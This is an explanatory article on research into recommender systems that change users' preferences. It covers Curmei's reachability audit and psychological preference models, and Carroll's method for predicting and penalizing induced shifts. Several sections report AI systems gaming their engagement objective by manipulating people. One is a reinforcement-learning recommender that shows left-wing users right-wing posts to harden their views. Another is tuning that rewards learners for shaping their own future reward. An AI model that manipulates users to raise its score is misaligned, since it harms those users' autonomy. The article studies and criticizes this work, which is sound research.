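# Mihaela Curmei and the debate over recommender systems that change preferences

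## Why a recommender's influence on preferences is an alignment problem

Mihaela Curmei is a computer scientist who completed her PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in the summer of 2024 under Benjamin Recht. Part of her research concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, songs, posts or articles to show a person. She co-wrote one paper that measures how far users can steer a recommender, and another that models how recommendations change users. In her thesis, *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems* (2024), she described the worry behind the second paper, that a recommender might achieve high engagement (clicks, watch time, good ratings) "not by accurately predicting preferences but by shaping them to be more predictable". Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue what people want from them, had arrived at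 the same worry.

### Vectors, ratings and softmax

Much of the research on this question uses one basic model. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) represent each user's tastes as a list of numbers, called a preference vector, and each item as a vector of the same length. The user's rating of an item is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) plus random noise.

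If the two dimensions are sport and politics, a user who likes sport and dislikes politics might have the vector (0.8, −0.6). A report on politics in sport, with the vector (1, 1), then scores 0.8 × 1 + (−0.6) × 1 = 0.2. The recommender could always pick the item with the highest score. Under softmax selection, it instead picks at random, with each item's probability proportional to e^(β × score), so a higher β makes the choice less random.

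| Item | Item vector | Rating | Chance of selection, β = 1 | Chance of selection, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 56% | 85% |
| Report on politics in sport | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 31% | 14% |
| Political speech | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 14% | 1% |

If a user's tastes stay fixed, softmax gives the most varied selection possible for any given expected rating, which is one reason researchers like it.

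The recommender cannot observe the user's true vector, so it works from an estimate that it corrects after each reaction. When the estimate moves towards the true vector, the recommender is learning about the user. But what the recommender shows can also change the user, which moves the true vector. This change is an induced preference shift. Much recommender research assumes that only the estimate moves.

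### How changing the user can raise the score

Platforms commonly judge a recommender by engagement. Suppose that after a month of football highlights the user above has the vector (1.6, −0.6). The highlights now rate 1.6, double their old score, so by the platform's measure they are doing twice as well, even though the catalogue is no better and the recommender's predictions are no more accurate. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, so long as the user stayed engaged. Some tastes may also produce more engagement than others, because the platform has more content for them or because they are stronger.

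More data and better training tend to remove ordinary prediction errors, because those errors lower the recommender's score. But when shifting users' preferences raises the score, better training makes the shift more likely, which is why the problem belongs to alignment. The designers wanted satisfied users and chose a number to stand for satisfaction, but the recommender can raise that number in a way they did not have in mind.

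Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early formal account of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. They named the second route auto-induced distributional shift, which covers both changing a given user's interests and driving away users who are hard to predict. They did not think such shifts were bad in themselves, since a collision alarm, for example, is meant to change how drivers behave.

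Whether a system finds the second route depends largely on how far ahead it is trained to optimize. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with a small simulation. A recommender shows a user thirty political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. One simulated user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of all others.

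Thirty left-wing posts get 12 clicks from this user on average. Suppose, for illustration, that showing ten right-wing posts first is enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to the 75% ceiling. Those ten posts get one click and the twenty left-wing posts that follow get fifteen, for a total of 16. Showing right-wing posts first gets more clicks overall as long as it takes sixteen or fewer of them to reach the ceiling. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to maximize total reward over many steps, therefore favours this strategy.

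Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which way they leaned and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, even though this lost clicks. Then it went back to left-wing posts, which the users clicked on. It used the strategy on all of the five simulated users except the centrist.

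They called this "user tampering" and defined both when it is learnable and when a system exploits it. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect the user's opinions and gain reward by doing so. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations didn't affect opinions. The distinction matters because a system that has an incentive to tamper may not act on it.

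The simulation is weak evidence about actual platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the hardening rule by hand, loosely following studies of political polarization, so the result shows that a capable learner will find a way to influence preferences where one exists, but is little guide to how often one exists. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

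One possible repair is to reward the system according to the predictions of a fixed model of what the user liked at the outset. This removes the system's incentive to change the user, but someone who becomes interested in politics on their own will still be shown very little of it. Any repair of this kind needs a way to distinguish changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway, a problem Kasirzadeh and Evans considered unresolved.

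### Myopic systems

A myopic recommender maximizes only the user's immediate reaction. With the left-wing user above, it compares 40% with 10% and shows the left-wing post every time, never taking the detour. It can still change what people like. If a user comes to like football more by seeing more of it, a recommender that shows football because football rates highest today will push the user further towards football. The user's later ratings rise, but training doesn't reward the system for that rise, so the shift is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues warn that such side effects can still be systematic and unwanted.

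Krueger and colleagues add that removing a system's incentive to change preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

Keeping a system myopic is difficult. In one test, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, where defecting raises the immediate reward and cooperating raises later rewards. A myopic agent always defects. Simple learning algorithms generally stayed myopic in such tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners now failed to stay myopic at high rates, even though the performance measure was the same. Population-based training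 compares learners over a longer period, so it selects those that happened to make their own future easier.

In a simulated news feed, recommenders tuned this way made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers tried to remedy this by rotating learners among different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but failed in the news feed. The researchers had built drift into that simulation, so their finding is only that the tuning increased it. Even so, an engineer could bring back the incentive to influence users by changing a tuning procedure, without changing the objective.

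### Hadfield-Menell on what to measure instead

Curmei's work is linked to alignment research largely through citations and through co-authors like Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who earned his PhD at Berkeley and later moved to MIT. He co-wrote the paper on preference models with Curmei and the paper on predicting and penalizing preference shifts with Carroll. In her thesis, Curmei mostly writes about feedback loops and dynamics. In the acknowledgments, she thanks Andreas Haupt, another co-author of the preference models paper, for challenging her to articulate the normative implications of her work.

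A May 2021 interview on Imbue's podcast, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, is a better guide to Hadfield-Menell's personal opinions than the papers he co-signed. He begins his case against engagement there by arguing that a platform has an enormous amount of data about what people will do, but hardly any about whether it is good that they do it. The crudest recommender uses billions of observations to predict clicks, while the only judgment of value is the decision to reward clicks. That one decision can contain only a limited amount of information, however carefully someone makes it.

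He argued that engagement and watch time are easy to measure and profitable to maximize, while the harms they cause are hard to measure and so get ignored. He suspected that systems maximizing watch time were already exploiting manipulative patterns in behavioural data. He inferred this from incentives, and said there was no good way to see what was going wrong.

He could also draw on a formal result from a 2020 paper he co-wrote on misaligned objectives. In the paper's model, optimizing any fixed proxy for what a person values helps at first but eventually does harm, because the system diverts resources from whatever the proxy leaves out. Updating the proxy often enough avoids this, since each version then only has to lead to improvement until the next update.

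He thinks data about what people value is worth paying for, and said that if it were up to him, platforms would run paid studies of their users to set the defaults. His larger proposal is a marketplace of metrics. Outside organizations would define and maintain measures of, say, hate speech or a balanced information diet, and users would choose which ones should shape their feeds.

The platform would still decide which metrics to allow and what range of settings users could choose for each. It might, for instance, forbid users from setting a partisan news source to 0% or 100%. Hadfield-Menell thought this would be easier to regulate than the present arrangement, in which companies define the metrics internally, and fairer to communities whose ideas of hateful speech differ from the companies'.

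The papers he co-authored make a similar but milder argument. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues reviewed how large platforms had already modified their recommenders. The companies typically noticed a problem such as clickbait, trained a classifier on human-labelled examples, and adjusted the ranking. Stray and colleagues object that this approach deals with one problem at a time, often late, and favours the problems that designers and their friends see. For example, optimising for time spent in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

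The paper recommends alternatives such as better measures of well-being, interfaces that let a system learn values interactively, and a monthly summary of what a user saw, which the user would rate after some reflection. It addresses who should decide with the example of a food delivery charity where volunteer drivers, donors, recipients and staff each built a model of their own views. The models then voted on the allocation rule. Participants found the result fairer, and the distribution of food improved.

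*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) has twenty-one authors, several of them at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, so there is even less reason to read it as a statement of Hadfield-Menell's own beliefs. It offers no general theory of alignment for recommenders. Most usefully here, it distinguishes control, meaning a say over what the recommender shows, from agency, meaning control over the rest of one's life. Both can conflict with a user's welfare. Stray, Halevy and colleagues leave open whether a platform may refuse a user's explicit request for dieting videos if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos harm people with eating disorders.

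Other research supports the narrower claim that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the assumption that people's actions reveal their wishes is a more basic problem than any platform's incentives. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, found in a large online survey that people choose some content in order to influence what they will get later. A click may therefore be an attempt to steer recommendations, and a system that treats it only as a sign of enjoyment will misinterpret it. One of their proposed remedies, according to a talk abstract from Caltech's Linde Institute, is to tell users that the system will infer nothing from their watching content that everybody likes.

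### Objections

Hadfield-Menell brings up the industry's usual reply that no one uses controls. He also cites a well-known study in which shoppers with many jams to choose from ended up less happy. He answers that existing controls give no feedback. A user who presses "show less often" enters a kind of contract without knowing what the company has promised. He thinks it would help to give users better feedback and to let them delegate control to an institution they trust or to a relative, such as a cousin who looks after a grandmother's account.

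This is a reasonable diagnosis, but it does not show that people would use better controls. The 2022 synthesis he co-signed still lists controls that people use as an open problem, and notes that sham controls can make users more satisfied while working ones go unnoticed. Surveys are the obvious substitute, but they reach few people. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests extrapolating from those who answer to those who don't. Meanwhile, platforms have begun to offer more control for their own reasons. Threads launched a feature called "Your Algo" in June 2026, and Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* describes customizable feeds as a way for social media companies to boost engagement.

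A more serious objection follows from a remark by Krueger and colleagues, who were not writing about Hadfield-Menell. Training on human feedback does not remove the incentive to change people, because a system can get better feedback by altering the preferences of whoever gives it. If recommendations can change what people click on, they can presumably also change what people say in a survey or which metric they subscribe to. Asking users would then reveal regret and impulse, which clicks miss, but not a change that the user has come to endorse.

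Reflection after the fact is a partial answer. Metrics controlled by outside institutions are perhaps a better one, since an institution's definition of hate speech does not change with one user's tastes. Neither settles which changes in a person are acceptable. Hadfield-Menell said in the Imbue interview that "we don't really know" whether a given sequence of changes is all right, although he had been working for some time on mathematical models of preference shift and could measure how far a person's preferences had moved from a baseline.

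## Curmei's audit of user control and her simulations of preference change

Hadfield-Menell wanted users to have more control over their feeds. Before working with him on preference models, Curmei worked with Sarah Dean and Benjamin Recht to measure how much control users already have through ordinary ratings.

### The reachability audit

In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) asked whether a user could change their ratings in any way that would make the recommender show them a given film. They tested models trained on MovieLens 10M, a public dataset of about ten million ratings of 10,681 films. For users who had rated fewer than 100 films, only about 60% of the films passed the test of availability with the smallest model, while about 99% passed with the largest models. The test can miss some available films, so these figures are lower bounds on the share available.

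The question needs changing for a recommender that uses softmax, since every item then has some chance of selection. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, asked instead how high a user could push that chance. The maximum reachability of item i for user u is

ρ*(u, i) = the maximum, over all allowed actions, of the probability that the recommender shows i to u.

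An action here means giving new ratings to a set of items, such as the user's top ten recommendations. Calculating how likely users are to reach an item would require a model of how people rate things, but calculating the maximum probability requires only a list of the actions that the interface allows.

The researchers then ran an audit on MovieLens 1M, a smaller dataset. They averaged each film's maximum reachability over users to get its best-case availability, and compared this with its popularity, measured by its average rating. The baseline is the film's availability when users don't act strategically.

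| Recommender | How it predicts a rating | Correlation of popularity with baseline availability | Correlation of popularity with best-case availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | From the user's ratings of similar films | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Matrix factorization | From learned vectors for users and films | 0.83 | 0.50 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and Curmei's thesis. The paper's main text has 0.87 and 0.57 for matrix factorization.

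With the nearest-neighbour recommender, users can raise their chance of seeing a poorly rated film, but whatever they do, well-rated films remain easier to reach. With matrix factorization, users could undo much of this bias, so if it persists in practice, their own behaviour is partly why.

In a nearest-neighbour system, a new rating affects only the predictions for similar films, and the ten films at the top of a user's list tend to resemble one another. When Curmei and colleagues let users re-rate ten random films from their own history instead, the bias largely disappeared. A different interface could therefore reduce the bias, and they suggest a sidebar that encourages people to re-rate old items.

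They also proved that a recommender can give users more control without becoming less accurate. Appending one number to each vector in a matrix factorization model can make every item reachable without changing any prediction. But the proof assumes that users control at least 65 ratings in a model of the size they audited, and that they can give ratings of any size, which no five-star scale permits.

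The audit assumes perfectly strategic users who know how the model works. Low reachability therefore reflects a real limit, but someone who doesn't know which ratings to change may get little use from high reachability.

### Three psychological effects as formulas

The audit covers a single round of recommendations. Studying how preferences change over many rounds does require a model of behaviour. In their 2022 paper on preference models, Curmei, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Recht took three effects from experimental psychology and wrote each as a rule for updating the preference vector. In all three rules, a number γ between 0 and 1 sets the speed of change.

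Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In a well-known case from 1968, a student attended a course at Oregon State University covered in a black bag, and classmates who were hostile at first later became friendly. For evidence closer to recommenders, the paper turns to an experiment by Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield, who repeatedly showed people pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each additional exposure raised the attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points. The update rule is

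new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference).

The user moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the recommender shows. Take someone who dislikes sport, with the preference vector (−1, 0), and a sports item with the vector (1, 0). With γ = 0.1, the user's first number rises by a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 at each exposure:

| Exposures | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
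|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the sports item | −1.00 | −0.80 | −0.46 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The rating turns positive at the seventh exposure. This change is faster than in the experiment, since the first exposure moves the rating 10% of the way from −1 to 1, whereas the experiment's 0.2 points is about 3% of the range of a 7-point scale. Curmei and colleagues used γ = 0.1 in many of their simulations without fitting it to data.

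They describe the rule as making users like content more when they are exposed to it, but this is only true up to a point. Since the rating is the dot product of preference and item, multiplying both sides of the rule by the item's vector gives

change in rating = γ × (item length squared − current rating).

Exposure therefore raises a rating that is below the item's squared length and lowers one that is above it. The football highlights have a squared length of 1, so after one more set, the rating given by the fan with the vector (0.8, −0.6) would rise from 0.8 to 0.82, while another viewer's rating of 1.6 would fall to 1.54. The fan's dislike of politics would also fade, from −0.6 to −0.54, because the rule moves the whole vector towards an item with no political content. Both consequences come from the formula's simplicity rather than from the experiments.

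Operant conditioning is learning from reward and punishment, as when B. F. Skinner's hungry rats pressed a button more and more often because it released food. Curmei and colleagues translate this into surprise. Content that is better than the user has come to expect pulls the preference vector towards the item, and disappointing content pushes it towards the item's opposite:

new preference = old preference + γ × |surprise| × (± item − old preference),

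with a plus sign for good surprises and a minus sign for bad ones. Surprise depends on the gap between the current rating and a weighted average of past ratings, in which recent ones count for more.

Suppose a user with the vector (0.5, 0) sees the item (1, 0), which they rate 0.5. If they expected 0.2, the rule with γ = 0.1 raises the rating by about 0.015. If they expected 0.8, it lowers the rating by about 0.044. The disappointment has about three times the effect of an equally large pleasant surprise because the item's opposite is three times as far from the user's vector as the item is. Curmei and colleagues noticed this asymmetry in their simulations and suggested that real users may not show it.

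The printed formula for surprise contains a sign error. It subtracts the current rating from the expected one, which makes a pleasant surprise negative, contrary to the text. Curmei's thesis has the same formula. The simulated behaviour described in both places fits the text, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the results.

The psychological support is also weakest for conditioning. The paper has no effect size for it comparable to the 0.2 points for mere exposure. The nearest evidence is a simulated online shopping experiment, in which a significant fraction of people followed rewards such as cheaper or faster delivery. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning is a theory of behaviour and that they had to assume it also applies to preferences.

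Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to a usual level after a change. In a study of music by Nelson and Meyvis, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. The rule is

new preference = old preference + γ × (baseline preference − old preference).

With γ = 0.01, the value used in the simulations, any departure from the baseline shrinks by half in 69 steps. The formula does not include the recommended item, so the song study is an awkward fit, since its listeners were tiring of the particular song they were hearing. The study is also hard to reconcile with the mere-exposure effect, because more exposure reduced enjoyment. The paper does not establish which effect should dominate for which kind of content.

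### What the simulated users did

Curmei and colleagues generated thousands of random items and let a recommender learn a simulated user's tastes from noisy ratings while those tastes changed. They compared softmax selection with picking items at random, always showing the same item, and always showing the item with the highest predicted rating (greedy selection). They repeated the simulations with a recommender that knew the user's true preferences. The patterns were much the same, so they come mainly from changes in the user rather than errors in the recommender's estimates.

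Under mere exposure, the greedy recommender soon settled on one item, and the user's preferences converged on it. With softmax, the preferences drifted around the whole item space. A low β made them move faster but kept them weak, while a high β produced stronger tastes and higher engagement. Ratings stayed fairly constant even as the recommended content changed. A platform that tracked only ratings would therefore see a steadily satisfied user and could miss how far the user's tastes had moved.

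Operant conditioning made the user's preferences oscillate. At first the user expects little, so a good item pleasantly surprises them. They come to like it more, the greedy recommender shows it again, and its rating keeps exceeding their expectations. Eventually expectations catch up, and a little random noise is enough to disappoint the user. Their liking then drops sharply while expectations lag behind, which makes the next showing even more disappointing. The user ends up bored, with almost no preferences, until expectations fall far enough for something else to please them. Softmax selection weakened this cycle but did not remove it, and the swings grew larger and more frequent as β increased.

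Hedonic adaptation alone brings the user back to the baseline whatever the recommender does. Combined with either of the other effects, it pulled only weakly, so preferences still drifted or oscillated, but mostly toward the baseline. For example, if the sports-averse user above has a baseline of (−1, 0) and the recommender shows the sports item forever, their rating settles at about 0.82 instead of 1.

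### Runaway preferences and the missing test

Curmei and colleagues turned their approach into a method with four steps:

1. State a psychological effect and review the evidence for it.
2. Write it as a formula.
3. Work out what the formula predicts, by theory or simulation.
4. Test the predictions on data from a working recommender.

They used the method to criticize earlier models in which recommendations drive people to extremes. One such model comes from *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). It represents a user's interest in an item as a single number, and the chance of a click rises with that number along an S-shaped curve. In the basic case, each click raises the interest by a small step, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so their interest tends to grow,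 which makes further clicks more likely. At an interest of −1, the reverse happens.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, interest in an item that the system never stops showing will grow or fall without limit. In their simulation with 100 items, every recommender except the random one quickly narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to five items. They found two remedies, continual random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items.

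Curmei and colleagues object that unlimited interest in one kind of content is not a plausible prediction, and all three of their own rules keep preferences bounded. An appendix by Jiang and colleagues weakens this objection by extending their result to a bounded scale, where interest moves toward the ends of the scale instead of infinity. Jiang's model and the mere-exposure model also agree more than the criticism implies, because a mere-exposure user with a greedy recommender also ends up fixed on a single item, though with only a moderate liking for it. The models differ in how intense the interest becomes, and only data on people could settle that.

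*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, argues that recommendations make preferences more extreme. To support this, it proves that the recommender's estimates of those preferences grow without limit. Curmei and colleagues object that in this model the estimates act directly on the user's true preferences, which may get the causal relationship wrong. This seems a stronger objection, since users see only the items the recommender chooses based on its estimates, not the estimates themselves. Curmei and colleagues also object that Carroll's user model borrows a psychological theory with no discussion of whether it applies to recommenders.

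Their comment on a model of music listening by Sanna Passino and colleagues is a better example of what psychology can add. The model has the same formula as mere exposure but no psychological explanation. Once the effect is recognized as mere exposure, the product experiment suggests that γ should be larger for people who have music on in the background, because exposure worked better in that experiment when it did not draw attention.

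Curmei and colleagues did not carry out the fourth step, testing on data, and they do not claim that their models will fit data from real recommenders well. In her thesis two years later, Curmei still listed estimating such models from data as future work. Without that test, the case against rival models depends on which predictions seem plausible, and the conditioning model's predictions are not clearly more plausible. The researchers knew of no evidence in psychology for the oscillations it predicts. To their credit, they took this as a reason why their formula should be doubted and tested on a working system.

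### The persistent recommender

The models also matter for how platforms judge recommenders. Engagement is a measure of success with known faults, and an obvious remedy is to also measure the diversity of what people consume. Softmax is the best compromise between engagement and diversity only while tastes stay fixed. Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender that beats it on both measures when tastes can change.

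They call it persistent. It applies softmax only to items that lie in the direction the user's estimated preferences have just moved. If the user has been drifting from sport towards politics, it withholds items that lie back towards sport. Under mere exposure, each item then moves the user's preferences further in the same direction, and they move through the space of items faster than under ordinary softmax. Engagement stays high because users always see things they currently like. Measured diversity is also high because they consume a wide range of content over time.

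When preferences were fixed, the persistent recommender did worse than softmax. When preferences changed through mere exposure, with γ = 0.1, it did strictly better on both engagement and diversity. It did so by steering the user's preferences, which Curmei and colleagues consider arguably undesirable. The diversity measure reflects how evenly consumption is spread over items, so it cannot distinguish a person with broad interests from one whom the system has pushed from one narrow interest to the next.

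The simulation had only two dimensions and one assumed effect, so it illustrates what can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it does. Curmei and colleagues wrote the manipulation into the formula by hand, where any reader can see it. They warn that in practice an algorithm that improves both measures may be more opaque. Engineers who chose between systems by these two measures could then unknowingly select one that manipulates users.

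## Carroll's method for predicting and penalizing preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues proposed a check that might catch such a recommender before anyone deploys it. Engineers would predict how a new recommender will change its users' preferences, compare those changes with ones they consider harmless, and train the recommender to keep its effects close to the harmless ones. The group published an extended abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, in 2021, a year before the full paper.

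### Predicting what a new recommender will do

The method starts from a log of the slates, or lists of items, that a platform showed its users and the one item each user picked from each slate. The log doesn't include the users' preferences, so the researchers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to infer them. Given a user's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference vector. A fixed choice rule, again softmax, converts this distribution into a prediction of which item the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the log.

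The trained network can then stand in for users who meet a new recommender:

1. The new recommender chooses a slate.
2. The network estimates the user's preferences, and the simulation draws a pick from the resulting probabilities.
3. The slate and the pick join the user's history, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how preferences will change. But the old recommender may already have changed the preferences of the users in the log, and a forecast that starts from today would not account for that change. The researchers therefore train one more network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

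### Two baselines and a penalty

Carroll and colleagues name some ways preferences could change over time that they trust, called safe shifts, and treat large departures from them as suspect. They do not try to define a good preference change. Curmei and colleagues describe safe shifts as those deemed "desirable", which is a stronger claim than Carroll's paper makes.

The first safe shift is no change, so the baseline is the user's initial preferences. The second is the natural preference shift, the change a user would undergo if the recommender picked content at random. Ideally, the researchers would know how people would develop if they could access and take in all content. They use a random feed as a practical substitute because it at least removes the recommender's own choices.

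They measure the distance from a safe shift in ratings of the items that the user actually consumed:

penalty = rating by actual preferences − rating by safe preferences, summed over all steps.

The football fan's vector went from (0.8, −0.6) to (1.6, −0.6) after a month of highlights. In this example, a random feed would have led to (0.9, −0.5). The highlights score 1.6 under the fan's current preferences, 0.8 under the initial ones and 0.9 under the natural ones. The penalties are therefore 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 relative to the initial preferences and 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7 relative to the natural ones.

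Subtracting a weighted version of each penalty from engagement leaves a weighted sum of the three ratings. The experiments gave them equal weight, so the penalized recommender maximizes

rating by current preferences + rating by initial preferences + rating by natural preferences.

For the highlights, this is 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 3.3. If the fan's tastes had not changed, the same highlights would have scored only 2.5. The penalized recommender therefore still scores higher by intensifying a taste the user already has. The penalty also covers only changes that affect the ratings of what the user consumes, so it would be the same if the month of football had also erased the fan's dislike of politics.

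The sum is better at detecting changes of direction. For instance, Curmei's persistent recommender would probably score badly, because it leads users all the way around the space of items, and they would give about half of what they consumed a negative rating if they judged it by their initial preferences.

### The experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested the method in simulation because no one can observe a real person's true preferences to check an estimate. Each simulated preference is a vector of length 1 that points to a spot on a circle, so it can change direction but not strength. The available content is spread evenly around the circle. The log contains 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, of which the researchers used 7,500 for training and the rest for checking.

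The simulated users follow a rule adapted from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. When people consider a new worldview, they weigh what they expect to experience both by their current standards and by the new ones. The online appendix of Bernheim and colleagues gives the value of a switch, for someone who looks only at the next choice, as

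λ × value by current standards + (1 − λ) × value by new standards.

Carroll's users have λ = 0.9, which makes their preferences fairly resistant to change. Suppose a user values politics at 1 and sport at 0. If they expect a feed with both, keeping their tastes and picking politics is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, while becoming a sports fan and picking sport is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so they tend to keep their tastes. If they expect only sport, keeping their tastes is worth 0 and switching is still worth 0.1, so they tend to switch. A recommender can therefore change these users' preferences by withholding what they like. Carroll and colleagues added the expectations about future feeds, and assumed that users overestimate how common the most frequent items in the current feed will be.

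The researchers also designed the setup so that changing users' preferences could increase engagement. Users with some preferences more consistently choose what they like best, which produces more engagement. This consistency peaks at 270° on the circle, with a much lower peak at 80°. Users start around 130° and drift towards 80° with a random feed. Reinforcement learning instead moves them to the far side of the circle, and a myopic recommender pushes them the same way more weakly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that not every real setting will have this property.

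| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | Rating by initial preferences | Rating by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty, trained only in the learned simulator | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

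Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement. But users would have been indifferent to what they ended up consuming if they had judged it by their initial preferences, and they would have disliked it if they had judged it by their natural preferences.

The penalized recommender was trained to maximize the same sum on which it scored 16.05, so the score shows that the training worked but gives little evidence about whether users are better off. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with unpenalized reinforcement learning, to below the level of the plain myopic system. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a platform that depends on engagement might disagree.

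The penalized myopic recommender beat the unpenalized one even on engagement. This was probably luck, since the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

The last row matters most in practice because a platform could not train on its users' true preferences. This recommender trained only on users simulated by the network and still scored 15.52 with the "true" users.

The network was less reliable for detecting unwanted preference shifts. For an unpenalized recommender trained in the simulator, it estimated a sum of 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. It estimated the rating by natural preferences at 1.48, but the true rating was −1.83. Engineers relying on that estimate would have concluded that these users would have come to like such content anyway. Carroll and colleagues note that the estimates are too optimistic but stress that they preserve the ranking of the systems. The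 estimates do keep both penalized systems well ahead, although they swap the order of those two. Engineers who tested a recommender with nothing to compare it to could still be falsely reassured.

The training data also made the task easier. The recommenders that produced the log chose slates at random, and about 40% of the slates offered the full range of content, as the random baseline does. A commercial platform's log would come mostly from systems optimized for engagement, so the network would have to extrapolate much further to estimate a natural shift.

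### Hand-written or learned users

Curmei and colleagues objected that the 2021 version of the Carroll group's paper borrowed a theory without discussing whether it applies to recommenders. In Example 6.2 of their own paper, they grant that the theory of chosen preferences can explain several effects, including sour grapes, the tendency to like things less when they are out of reach. They add that Carroll's group could have used explicit psychological models to work out when users described by this theory behave like mere-exposure users.

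The formulas give a partial answer. If the feed contains only sport, both kinds of user move towards sport. If it contains sport and politics, a mere-exposure user moves towards whatever appears, while a politics fan with λ = 0.9 mostly stays put. Conditioning differs more sharply, because Curmei's conditioned users oscillate, whereas Bernheim and colleagues prove that someone who chooses preferences in this short-sighted way, from a fixed set of options, never cycles between worldviews. Carroll's version adds randomness and changing feeds, so the proof does not apply exactly, but regular cycles in real data would still be evidence against that version.

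Carroll's full paper came out shortly before Curmei's and does not reply to it, but it does defend learning from data as an improvement on earlier studies that wrote the rules for users by hand. Carroll and colleagues write such rules themselves only to test their method. With a log from real people, they would not need the theory of chosen preferences behind those rules. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, use the two papers to illustrate the two main ways to model changing preferences, which are to take a model from existing literature or to learn one from data.

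The network learns from data but still depends on a psychological assumption, the rule for how users choose. Suppose someone picks football over politics nine times out of ten. If β = 1 in the user's softmax rule, football must rate 2.2 points higher than politics to explain those choices, but if β = 2, meaning the person chooses more consistently, a gap of 1.1 points is enough. Someone who starts to choose more consistently could therefore appear to have changed their tastes even if they haven't.

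Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. When they gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice rule, its estimates stayed close to the best possible, though larger errors in the rule made them less accurate. A bad rule also made the network worse at predicting picks, so engineers could notice the drop in accuracy and use it to improve the rule.

Curmei's criticism applies to the evidence for Carroll's method but does not undermine the method itself, which could run without Bernheim's theory. Carroll's paper checked the network's forecasts only on simulated users whose behavior was written by hand. Curmei and colleagues had not tested their three alternative models on real users either. A simple next step would be to train Carroll's network on simulated users who follow mere exposure or conditioning and check whether its forecasts are accurate.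 Neither paper includes this test.

The two groups were hardly rival camps. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers, and Carroll's acknowledgments thank Curmei for helpful discussions.

### Whether the baselines deserve to be the standard

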